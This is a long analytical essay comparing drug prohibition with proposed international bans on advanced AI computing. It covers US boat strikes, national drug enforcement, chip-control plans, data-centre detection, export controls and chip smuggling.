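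A prize court decides whether a country may keep a ship it captured in war, and American prize courts last sat in the 1800s. *DOJ plans to revive maritime prize courts to seize Iranian oil tankers* (Revell, 2026) reports that the proceeds from the seizures would go to the Treasury. Brett and Evans (2026), in *Prize Courts Are Still Good Law*, think the proposal is based on a misunderstanding of modern naval warfare. The proposal is part of the war with Iran, so it is not evidence that drug enforcement escalated.

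### The legal argument

Police may kill a suspect only to stop an immediate threat to life, but soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The administration told Congress that the United States is in such a conflict with the cartels, that the smugglers are "unlawful combatants", and that drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack that justifies self-defence.

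Before the strikes began, the Justice Department wrote a secret opinion to protect the service members involved from prosecution. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion treats the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them funds the cartels' side of the conflict. In October 2025, KVIA carried a CNN report that Congress had repeatedly asked for the opinion without receiving it.

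Most outside experts in international law reject this reasoning, according to a case report for the American Society of International Law, *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026). Selling drugs does great harm but is not a use of military force. An armed conflict also requires sustained fighting against an organised armed group. In April 2025 the government's own intelligence analysts described Tren de Aragua, one of the listed gangs, as a decentralised group of loosely organised cells.

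The administration replies that the cartels are violent, well organised and equipped like paramilitary forces. That is plausible for some Mexican cartels, which have fought Mexico's army for years. But it does not show that they are fighting the United States, or that a man steering a cocaine boat is one of their gunmen. Pentagon officials told members of Congress that a target needed only a connection to a designated group, even if that connection was three steps removed from a known member.

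The argument about money has a precedent from 2015, when American aircraft bombed trucks carrying oil for the Islamic State after dropping leaflets to warn the drivers. But the Islamic State was using that income to fight a war, and the theory made the trucks targets, not the drivers. A Justice Department memo on Maduro's capture goes further and treats civilians who help with "war-sustaining activities" as lawful targets for soldiers to kill. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* disputes this, because under the law of war civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

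The strikes also raise a problem under American law. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to obtain approval from Congress for "hostilities". When that period ran out, the administration said the strikes were not hostilities because the boats could not endanger American forces. It thus relied on a state of war to justify killing the crews while denying that it needed a vote in Congress. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the campaign by 51 votes to 48.

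A report to the UN Human Rights Council in September 2026 concluded that the strikes break international law and could be crimes against humanity. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could still stop the strikes through the annual defence bill.

### Whether the strikes reduced the cocaine supply

The administration says the strikes have cut drug trafficking by up to 98 per cent. The Center Square reports that Southern Command, which runs the operation, won't release the measurements it uses to judge success. A year into the campaign, an official gave lower figures in Seapower, a naval magazine: 60 per cent in the eastern Caribbean and nearly 50 per cent in key parts of the eastern Pacific. Even if these figures are right, they cover particular stretches of sea, and smugglers can use others.

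The DEA, however, found that the boat strikes had not reduced the amount of cocaine entering the United States, according to an assessment disclosed in The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026). This is strong evidence because the DEA is part of the administration that ordered the strikes and had no obvious reason to play down their success.

Drug seizures are harder to interpret. The Coast Guard seized 36 per cent less between October 2025 and March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress. Fewer smugglers may have gone to sea, and some may have switched to shipping containers or to land routes through Central America. But the Coast Guard may also have missed more smugglers, because it had about two ships a day in the area in spring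 2026, down from five in August and September 2025.

According to the same report, the Coast Guard made 25 drug interdictions between April and June 2026, seizing nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detaining 45 people. Over the same months the military struck at least 19 boats and killed about 56 people. The interdictions produced evidence and suspects who could be questioned, while the strikes usually destroyed the evidence and killed the suspects. By the end of June, Southern Command had committed $820.9 million to the campaign, or roughly $12 million for each vessel destroyed.

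The boat strikes could do little to reduce overdoses. Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl killed more than 38,000 Americans in 2025, almost twice as many as cocaine, and fentanyl comes mainly overland from Mexico. General Francis Donovan, who heads Southern Command, told lawmakers in March that "boat strikes aren't the answer" (Winkie and Lybrand, 2026, *The US military hasn’t blown up an alleged drug boat*).

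### Why lethal force became available

Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the strikes by saying that the United States had stopped drug boats for years and "it doesn't work". Critics of prohibition describe this kind of escalation, but the failure of interdiction does not explain the timing well. Cocaine had been getting past the Navy and Coast Guard since 1989, and through six presidencies the United States had not responded by bombing the boats. In 2025 the Coast Guard was seizing drugs at a record pace, and overdose deaths had been falling for two years.

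The start of Trump's second term fits the date much better. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, recalled in a memoir that Trump asked in 2020 about firing missiles at drug laboratories in Mexico. Esper objected, and nothing happened. In 2025 fewer officials were in a position to refuse. Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, had dismissed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and an executive order made the legal views of the president and attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch.

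The Trump administration took its legal argument for killing smugglers from the campaign against al-Qaeda. After 2001, American governments had grown used to killing suspected terrorists abroad without trial, and Hegseth called the cartels "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere". But Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the September 2001 attacks, and it has never authorised force against the cartels.

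Calling traffickers terrorists was not enough by itself to bring American military strikes. The State Department listed the FARC as a terrorist organisation in 1997, and in 2002 Congress let Colombia use anti-drug aid against the group, but American forces did not bomb its cocaine boats. The police campaign in the Philippines showed that large-scale killing can also happen without the label.

Another possible motive was to put pressure on Venezuela. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told Vanity Fair that Trump wanted to keep blowing up boats until Maduro gave in. That may help explain why the campaign began in the Caribbean, but dozens of strikes followed Maduro's capture.

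The strikes are therefore best explained by a president who wanted to use force, few officials able to stop him, and a legal argument borrowed from counterterrorism. Because of drug prohibition, there were already targets to attack and ships watching them, but prohibition's failure alone did not lead to the strikes. A forecast of whether another ban would lead to military force, including an AI treaty that allowed it as a last resort, would have to consider who could order an attack and who could refuse.

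## Mild and harsh enforcement under the same treaties

A global ban does not appear to make enforcement harsh by itself. The five countries below have all joined the same three drug conventions, but their laws on how to treat offenders have little in common.

| Country | Someone caught with a small amount | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Appears before a panel, which may suggest treatment or impose a fine | 4 to 12 years in prison for ordinary trafficking |
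| Netherlands | Usually no prosecution for up to 5 grams of cannabis | Authorities tolerate cannabis "coffee shops"; long prison terms for smuggling drugs such as heroin |
| Canada | Adults may carry up to 30 grams of cannabis | Licensed cannabis shops; up to 14 years for selling without a licence |
| Singapore | Compulsory rehabilitation or up to 10 years in prison | Death for trafficking above set weights, with narrow exceptions |
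| Philippines | At least 12 years in prison for possessing heroin or methamphetamine | Life in prison by law, and thousands of killings outside the law from 2016 |

The five countries differ most in how they treat drug users and cannabis. All five still imprison people who traffic in heroin or cocaine, as the treaties require.

### Portugal's panels

In the late 1990s about 1 per cent of Portugal's population used heroin, and HIV was spreading quickly among people who injected it. Since July 2001, carrying up to ten days' supply of any drug for personal use has been an administrative offence, comparable to a traffic violation. The limits include 1 gram of heroin, 2 grams of cocaine and 25 grams of cannabis leaf. Police still confiscate the drugs and refer the user to a three-person regional panel, typically a lawyer and two specialists in health or social work.

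The panel interviews the user to judge whether he or she is dependent on drugs. What it can do next depends on the answer:

- It suspends the case of a user who is not dependent and has not come before a panel already.
- It also suspends the case of a dependent user who agrees to treatment.
- If a dependent user refuses treatment, it can order regular visits to a health service or ban the user from certain places, but it cannot impose a fine or force anyone into treatment.
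- Other users may have to pay a fine or do community service.

Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens assessed the results of Portugal's decriminalisation in a 2010 article in the *British Journal of Criminology*. The number of people sent to criminal courts for drug offences fell from about 14,000 in 2000 to between 5,000 and 5,500 a year. New HIV diagnoses among drug users fell from about 900 to fewer than 300 between 2000 and 2008, and deaths involving opiates also declined. Reported drug use among adults rose slightly, but it also rose in Spain and Italy, which had not changed their laws at the same time.

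The panels probably deserve only part of the credit. Portugal also expanded treatment, and the number of people receiving methadone or a similar substitute more than doubled between 1999 and 2003. Such treatment reduces injecting whether or not possession is a crime. It is clearer that Portugal removed criminal penalties for users without the surge in drug use that opponents had predicted. The International Narcotics Control Board at first questioned whether the law complied with the treaties, but in 2015 its president called Portugal's approach a model of best practice.

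### Cannabis in the Netherlands and Canada

The Netherlands has never legalised cannabis. Its prosecutors may decline to bring a case that would not serve the public interest, and under national guidelines they do not prosecute coffee shops that follow certain rules. A shop may not advertise, admit minors, sell other drugs or sell a customer more than 5 grams a day. This policy kept the country formally within the treaties but left the shops with no legal supplier. In a national trial, shops in ten municipalities now sell cannabis from licensed growers.

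The Netherlands tolerates cannabis but still polices other drugs strictly. In 2020 Dutch and French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with traffickers, and read the messages of tens of thousands of users. By 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests as a result. Intrusive surveillance can therefore grow even in a country that seldom punishes drug users, because traffickers are as hard to catch there as anywhere else.

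Canada went further and legalised the sale of cannabis to adults in October 2018. The foreign minister admitted beforehand that this would breach the conventions. The Board objected, but no embargo followed, and Canada kept exporting medical cannabis. Germany's more cautious 2024 law lets adults grow three plants or join a non-profit growing club but does not allow ordinary shops. Both cases suggest that a rich country risks little under the treaties when it softens enforcement.

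### Executions for drug offences

Singapore's courts must normally sentence to death anyone who traffics more than 15 grams of heroin or 500 grams of cannabis. The law presumes that a person carrying more than 2 grams of heroin intends to sell it, so the defendant has to prove otherwise. Since 2013 judges have been able to spare some couriers, mainly those whom prosecutors certify as having helped disrupt trafficking. Singapore hanged 15 people for drug offences in 2025, up from 8 in 2024.

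*The Death Penalty for Drug Offences* (Girelli, Jofré and Larasati, 2026) lists at least 1,212 executions for drug offences worldwide in 2025, nearly twice the 2024 total and the most since the count began in 2007. Iran carried out at least 955 of them, Saudi Arabia 240, Singapore 15 and Kuwait 2. The true number is higher, because the count leaves out China, Vietnam and North Korea, which keep their figures secret. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) gives 1,257. By either count, drug offences accounted for 46 per cent of all known executions.

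Thirty-six countries allow the death penalty for drug offences, but Harm Reduction International recorded executions for such offences in only eight countries between 2014 and 2023. Punishment differs most for cannabis. Saudi Arabia executed 101 people for cannabis-related crimes in 2025, while shops in Canada sold it legally.

Governments can also change course quickly. Confirmed executions for drug offenses fell from 369 in 2016 to 98 in 2018, after Iran raised the drug weights that carry a death sentence. The total reached 30 in 2020, when Saudi Arabia had stopped executing drug offenders, then rose every year from 2021. Saudi Arabia resumed these executions in 2022. The treaties did not change in these years. In Iran, executions for all crimes rose as protests grew, and Girelli and colleagues describe them as a tool of repression. If they are right, Iran was using drug charges for purposes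 other than drug control.

Drug use is low in Singapore, and the government credits the death penalty. But Singapore is also a small, rich island with tight borders, frequent drug testing and compulsory rehabilitation, so the effect of hanging traffickers is hard to isolate. Iran has executed far more people and still has a serious opium problem.

### The killings in the Philippines

The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 2006. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to kill drug criminals. Police and unidentified gunmen began shooting suspects within days of his taking office.

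Philippine law enforcement agencies acknowledge that 6,252 suspects died in anti-drug operations, and police said many of them had fought back. The highest estimates reach 30,000. AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians'* (2026) attributes that figure to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC), while ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) attributes it to human rights groups. Much of the gap arises because the higher estimates also include people shot by unidentified gunmen, some of whom may have had no link to the state. The official count is therefore a minimum, and the upper estimate is much less certain.

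Duterte's trial in The Hague opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors say are a sample of a much larger number. One count concerns his years as mayor of Davao City, where he allegedly founded and led a death squad. Prosecutors said hired killers there received less than $500 per victim. The other two counts concern targeted killings in 2016 and 2017 and police "clearance operations" between 2016 and 2018, when he was president.

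The defence says that there was no state-wide policy, that Duterte is not responsible for killings by police and armed groups, and that the deaths do not meet the threshold for crimes against humanity. The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over earlier crimes. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses. The journalist Maria Ressa testified in the first week, according to Gulf News' *From Maria Ressa's emotional testimony to Duterte's own words*. A verdict is unlikely before 2028.

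The conventions explain little about these killings. The Philippines had joined the last of them twenty years before Duterte became president, and the alleged Davao killings followed the ambitions of one local politician. Duterte was also not responding to measurements showing that earlier policy had failed. He claimed the country had as many as four million drug users, and in 2017 he dismissed the head of the national drugs board for citing the official estimate of 1.8 million. But the campaign was popular. In a June 2019 poll by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine research institute, 82 per cent of adults said they were satisfied with it.

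### Shorter sentences and legal cannabis in the United States

American drug penalties have fallen as well as risen. In 2014 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, lowered the recommended terms for most drug trafficking offences and applied the change to people already in prison. The change shortened about 30,000 prisoners' sentences by roughly two years on average. The First Step Act of 2018 let people sentenced under the old crack cocaine rules ask for shorter terms, and replaced mandatory life sentences for some repeat offenders with a minimum of 25 years. These measures help explain why the number of federal drug prisoners has fallen since 2011.

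Reforms can be partly undone. California voters reduced drug possession to a misdemeanour in 2014. In 2024 they let prosecutors charge it as a felony if the defendant has two or more earlier drug convictions, though defendants can avoid prison by completing treatment.

Enforcement has loosened most for cannabis. Many US states have legalised it for all adults, and nearly all allow medical use. Cannabis is still illegal under federal law, which overrides state law, but since the 2015 fiscal year Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical cannabis programmes. Recent administrations have seldom prosecuted people who follow their state's recreational rules.

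In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis, along with cannabis products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, from Schedule I of the federal drug law to the less restrictive Schedule III. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains how the department avoided the usual lengthy procedure. The law lets the attorney general place a drug in a schedule directly if a treaty requires the United States to control it. Government lawyers had concluded that Schedule III would satisfy most of the treaties' requirements, so the acting attorney general used this power to loosen the rules.

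To meet the remaining treaty requirements, the order also requires permits for importers and exporters. The 1961 convention requires a government to buy the whole cannabis harvest, so the order has the government buy it at a nominal price and sell it back. Licensed medical businesses that register with the DEA can now comply with federal drug law and deduct their expenses on their taxes. Recreational sales are still federal crimes, and would be even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III. The minimum sentences written specifically for cannabis have not changed.

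A separate proceeding will determine whether the rest of the drug is rescheduled too. In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their final arguments by early November and were awaiting the judge's decision.

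The administration that eased these controls was also destroying suspected drug boats from the air, so enforcement again eased in one area while it grew in another.

### Oregon's experiment

In November 2020, 58 per cent of Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug. From February 2021, police handed users a $100 ticket, which they could cancel by calling a hotline for a health assessment. The measure also directed cannabis tax revenue to treatment.

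Oregon drew inspiration from Portugal but left out the panels of three officials that Portuguese users have to meet in person. Drug users in Oregon could ignore their tickets with little consequence. State auditors found that the hotline received 119 calls in its first 15 months, which cost more than $7,000 each. Treatment money was slow to arrive. Meanwhile, opioid overdose deaths in the state rose from 280 in 2019 to 956 in 2022, and people used drugs openly in central Portland.

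Researchers disagree about whether the law caused any of these deaths. Noah Spencer (2023) compared Oregon with other states and attributed 182 additional deaths in 2021 to the law. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no association between the law and deaths once they accounted for fentanyl, which reached Oregon's drug market at about the same time as the law took effect. Their result is more convincing because fentanyl raised deaths sharply wherever it arrived, including in states that still arrested users.

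In early 2024, before researchers had settled the question, legislators from both parties voted to make possession a crime again, starting that September. Offenders can receive up to 180 days in jail, though many counties offer treatment as an alternative to prosecution. Possession was usually a misdemeanour before Measure 110 too, so the new law roughly restored the old penalties. The reversal also shows that a mild policy can lose support because of bad results it may not have caused.

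### Reviewing the treaties

The treaties are much harder to change than national laws. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs left the controls on coca leaf unchanged in March 2026, though WHO says countries can still protect traditional uses in their own laws. Bolivia had already protected coca chewing by withdrawing from the convention, with effect from 2012, and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation that allows it. Fifteen countries objected to the reservation, far fewer than the third of all members needed to block it.

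The Commission's expert panel has 19 independent members, and its recommendations are due in 2027, ahead of the 2029 review. The Commission chose ten members, the UN Secretary-General five, the International Narcotics Control Board three and the head of WHO one. According to UNODC, the co-chairs are Allan Rock of Canada and Natalie Morris-Sharma of Singapore. Cannabis is sold legally in Canada, while Singapore hangs people for trafficking it. The panel's mandate is to improve how states carry out the existing treaties, so it is unlikely to propose replacing them.

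The review may still matter because the Commission no longer decides by consensus. IDPC reports that members voted on every resolution in 2026, as in 2025. Under consensus, a few strict governments could weaken any resolution. Now a majority can overrule them, and in March only Argentina and the United States voted against a resolution endorsing a public health approach to drugs.

### Domestic politics or foreign pressure

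The variation among countries suggests that their own institutions determine how severely they enforce the treaties. Portugal, Singapore and the Philippines had all accepted the same duties, and most of the sharp changes in enforcement followed elections, referendums or decisions by national leaders. Critics of the drug war reply that many poorer countries never had a free choice. Girelli and colleagues argue that rich countries, especially the United States, disproportionately influence poorer countries' drug laws, funding and policing.

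American certification is the clearest example. A 1986 law required the president to judge each year whether the main drug-producing and transit countries were cooperating against drugs. Unless the president granted a waiver, a country that failed could lose most of its American aid, and the United States would vote against development bank loans to it.

Colombia failed the US certification for cooperation on drug control in 1996 and 1997. During those two years, its Congress strengthened asset forfeiture, lengthened drug sentences and restored the extradition of Colombians, which the 1991 constitution had banned. US pressure probably had an effect, since Washington had demanded such measures, but President Ernesto Samper also needed to answer accusations that traffickers had financed his election campaign.

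The United States applied the test unevenly. In February 1997, it failed Colombia for the second time but certified Mexico, whose anti-drug chief had just been arrested for protecting a trafficker. Mexico was a much more important trading partner. Congress softened the process in 2002, and a country now fails only if it has "failed demonstrably" to meet its obligations. In September 2025, President Trump applied that label to Colombia, which seized more cocaine that year than ever before, but he waived the loss of aid.

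Bolivia shows that a poor country can resist American pressure on drug policy but may be penalized for it. It passed a severe drug law under that pressure in 1988. In 2008, President Evo Morales, a former leader of the coca growers' union, expelled the DEA, and he let registered farmers grow small plots of coca. The United States responded by withdrawing trade preferences and finding every year that Bolivia had failed to meet its drug-control obligations.

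Foreign pressure does not explain the harshest punishments well. Iran, which carried out nearly four-fifths of the confirmed executions in 2025, had no reason to please Washington, and Singapore is rich enough to ignore it. Foreign governments have sometimes pushed for milder enforcement. President Obama's government criticised the Philippine killings in 2016, and Duterte responded with insults. Britain, Denmark and Ireland stopped funding UN anti-drug work in Iran in 2013 because of its executions, and this may have encouraged Iran to narrow its death penalty in 2017.

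In general, therefore, domestic politics explains how severely countries punish drug offences better than American pressure does. American pressure matters most for countries that depend on American aid or trade, and it explains specific measures such as extradition and forfeiture better than it explains killing. The treaties made that pressure easier to justify, because Washington could present its demands as duties the other country had already accepted.

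## What a ban on advanced computing would require

No government has banned advanced computing, so how closely a ban would resemble drug prohibition depends on what its advocates propose. Two detailed plans appeared in November 2025 and July 2026. One would halt the development of more powerful AI, possibly for decades. The other would let development continue at a pace the United States and China set together. Both would build on US export restrictions on advanced chips, which began in 2022 and are mainly meant to keep the chips from China.

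### A treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Scher and colleagues fear that AI far smarter than people would cause human extinction, and they want governments to prevent its creation until researchers know how to make it safe. The US and China would lead the treaty's members, and either could veto decisions by its technical body.

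The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a system.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from uses that the technical body considers safe, such as medical technology |

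The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do than how much computation went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

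A second limit would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a permitted run easily but a prohibited one only very slowly. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

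Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Each government would have 120 days to locate its large clusters, register them and move them to declared sites. Officials could require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and electricity use, interview technicians, reward whistleblowers and send police where they suspected concealment. Intelligence agencies would search for clusters in other countries. Scher and colleagues reject the easier course of tracking only new chips, because a developer could still train a dangerous system on old ones.

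At the declared sites, inspectors would check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Any chips they could not check would have to stay switched off. The drug treaties give international officials no comparable power to inspect.

The treaty would restrict research too, because better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and the factories that make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

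Each country would set its own penalties for researchers, and Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and monitor where they worked. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

Anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they meant to do. Singapore similarly presumes that anyone with more than 2 grams of heroin intends to sell it. The computing presumption would be harder to trigger by accident, because a run above 10²⁴ FLOP takes expensive equipment and planning.

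Treaty members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. They could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The treaty requires chips to be brought together in a few known places, partly because this would make them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think uncontrolled development creates more.

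### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI, published its own proposal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026):

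- Chip factories would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy AI chips would do the same, and would need permission to resell them.
- Data centres would register, accept inspections and protect themselves against cyberattack. Those that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove which code they were running.
- Software on the chips would eventually let either the US or China stop them at any time. Until it was ready, data centres would use cruder shut-off switches.

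These rules are a form of licensed control, and Alexander compares them to the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax. But Plan A also contains outright bans. *Executive summary*, an outside outline of the plan, describes a temporary worldwide halt to all new training while governments negotiate. Training would then resume under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. They would pause again in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people.

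After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but officials would not search for copies of older ones. Developers would have to publish their research methods, so that any company with enough permitted computing power could build a similar system. Scher and colleagues would ban publishing much of the same research. The two plans rest on opposite views of whether secrecy about methods makes the world safer, so a government could not simply combine them.

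Plan A would not restrict ordinary computers at first. The project estimates that training a single leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which could hardly be done in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap production and let manufacturers trade allowances, or require manufacturers to use chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence.

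Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. They report that the monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the necessary technology would take one or two years to prepare. But Scher and colleagues think controls built into the chips themselves could take two to five years if they must withstand covert tampering by a government, and they would rely on inspectors until then.

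### The companies that make AI chips

Advocates of both plans think governments could control chips because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues identify most of the bottlenecks below. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds the packaging stage and names the memory makers.

| Stage | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia designs the vast majority |
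| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market |
| Packaging processors together with memory | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML alone |

Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three factories can run. A new supplier would have to obtain lithography machines from ASML or invent a substitute, then master some of the most difficult manufacturing in the world, whereas a poppy farmer needs little more than land and seeds. Displacement of production, which has defeated many campaigns against coca and opium, would therefore be slow and hard to conceal.

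Methaqualone, which also came from a few factories, is a closer precedent. Ending that trade required every government with an important factory to cooperate, and a chip treaty would require the same. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could not easily join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear materials.

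China is also the most likely place for a second supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips there and SMIC makes them, but their output does not match Nvidia's and TSMC's. If China refused to join, it could keep expanding that industry regardless of what ASML's government decided. If it joined, its own officials would supervise the factories, and American inspectors would check their work.

Bottlenecks such as the lithography monopoly would let governments control only new chips, and companies have already made about 20 million advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that strict rules for even one part of the industry can be useful. That is plausible for chip production, since existing chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. Until then, a government that wanted to be certain of compliance would still have to search for them.

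### How small a data centre governments could find

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, asked how such a regime would fail as it had to control smaller amounts of computing power. They divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited work, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight proposals they reviewed focused mostly on the first task, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

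The first two tasks concern chips in known locations. If monitoring proved inadequate, officials could cut the power to a site, and if they lost track of new chips, they could halt production. They would have no such fallback for a data centre they had not found.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that governments could find most facilities with a computing capacity equal to about 10,000 H100s or more, provided nobody was hiding them. A facility with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Satellite images are the main tool because large data centres look different from other buildings, though smaller ones are harder to tell apart. If a government or company was trying to hide a site, even one with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

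The figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings are too few to establish a minimum detectable size, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the result as evidence that data centres of that size can be detected, and do not rule out finding smaller ones.

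Even so, 10,000 H100-equivalents is far more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. They think data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

How much this matters depends on where governments set the training limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten list has a limit of 10²⁵, which the same cluster would reach in 12 days. Two more would prohibit training only above 10²⁷, which would take the cluster more than three years to reach. Governments could enforce a high limit largely through satellites, factories and big companies. To enforce a low one, they would have to find facilities that look like ordinary commercial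 buildings, and would rely much more on informants, records and physical searches.

Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Plan A makes a more optimistic estimate, that the US and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to Plan A, a cheating government might keep the remaining 1.5 per cent, but would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

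### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has already tried to control who gets AI chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the US export rules partly to the idea that governments can control AI through hardware, and both plans rely on the same idea. Unlike the plans, the rules are meant to keep the US ahead of China and do not limit training by American companies. But they are an early test of whether officials can keep chips from determined buyers.

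| Date | Change | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips sold to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to more chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing system for most of the world | Tighter, but dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 restrictions lifted | Looser |
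| December 2025 | President Trump offers China the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Checks on buyers of chips approved for China | More sales, with more conditions |
| November 2026 | Licence required for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | Tighter |

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* called the January 2025 framework the most comprehensive American attempt yet to regulate worldwide access to computing power. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply. FDD (2025), a Washington research group that favours a hard line on China, called the H200 offer a grave error and wanted more investigators for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Drug laws seldom loosened this quickly. Nvidia, a powerful company, had sold China almost $18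 billion worth of H20s before the April ban, which gave it a large and legal interest in reversing the ban.

The January 2026 checks extended official oversight even though the rule itself was looser. According to Alexander, chipmakers must now investigate their customers much as banks do, and show that those customers investigate theirs. They must also certify how well buyers protect the chips from theft, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. Alexander thinks these conditions go a substantial part of the way toward Plan A's rules, but notes that they attracted almost no public attention.

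Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai objected to an American scheme under which any project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need approval from Washington before applying for an export licence. They said applicants would have to reveal sensitive commercial information without getting similar openness in return.

### Smuggling

Large numbers of chips have reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

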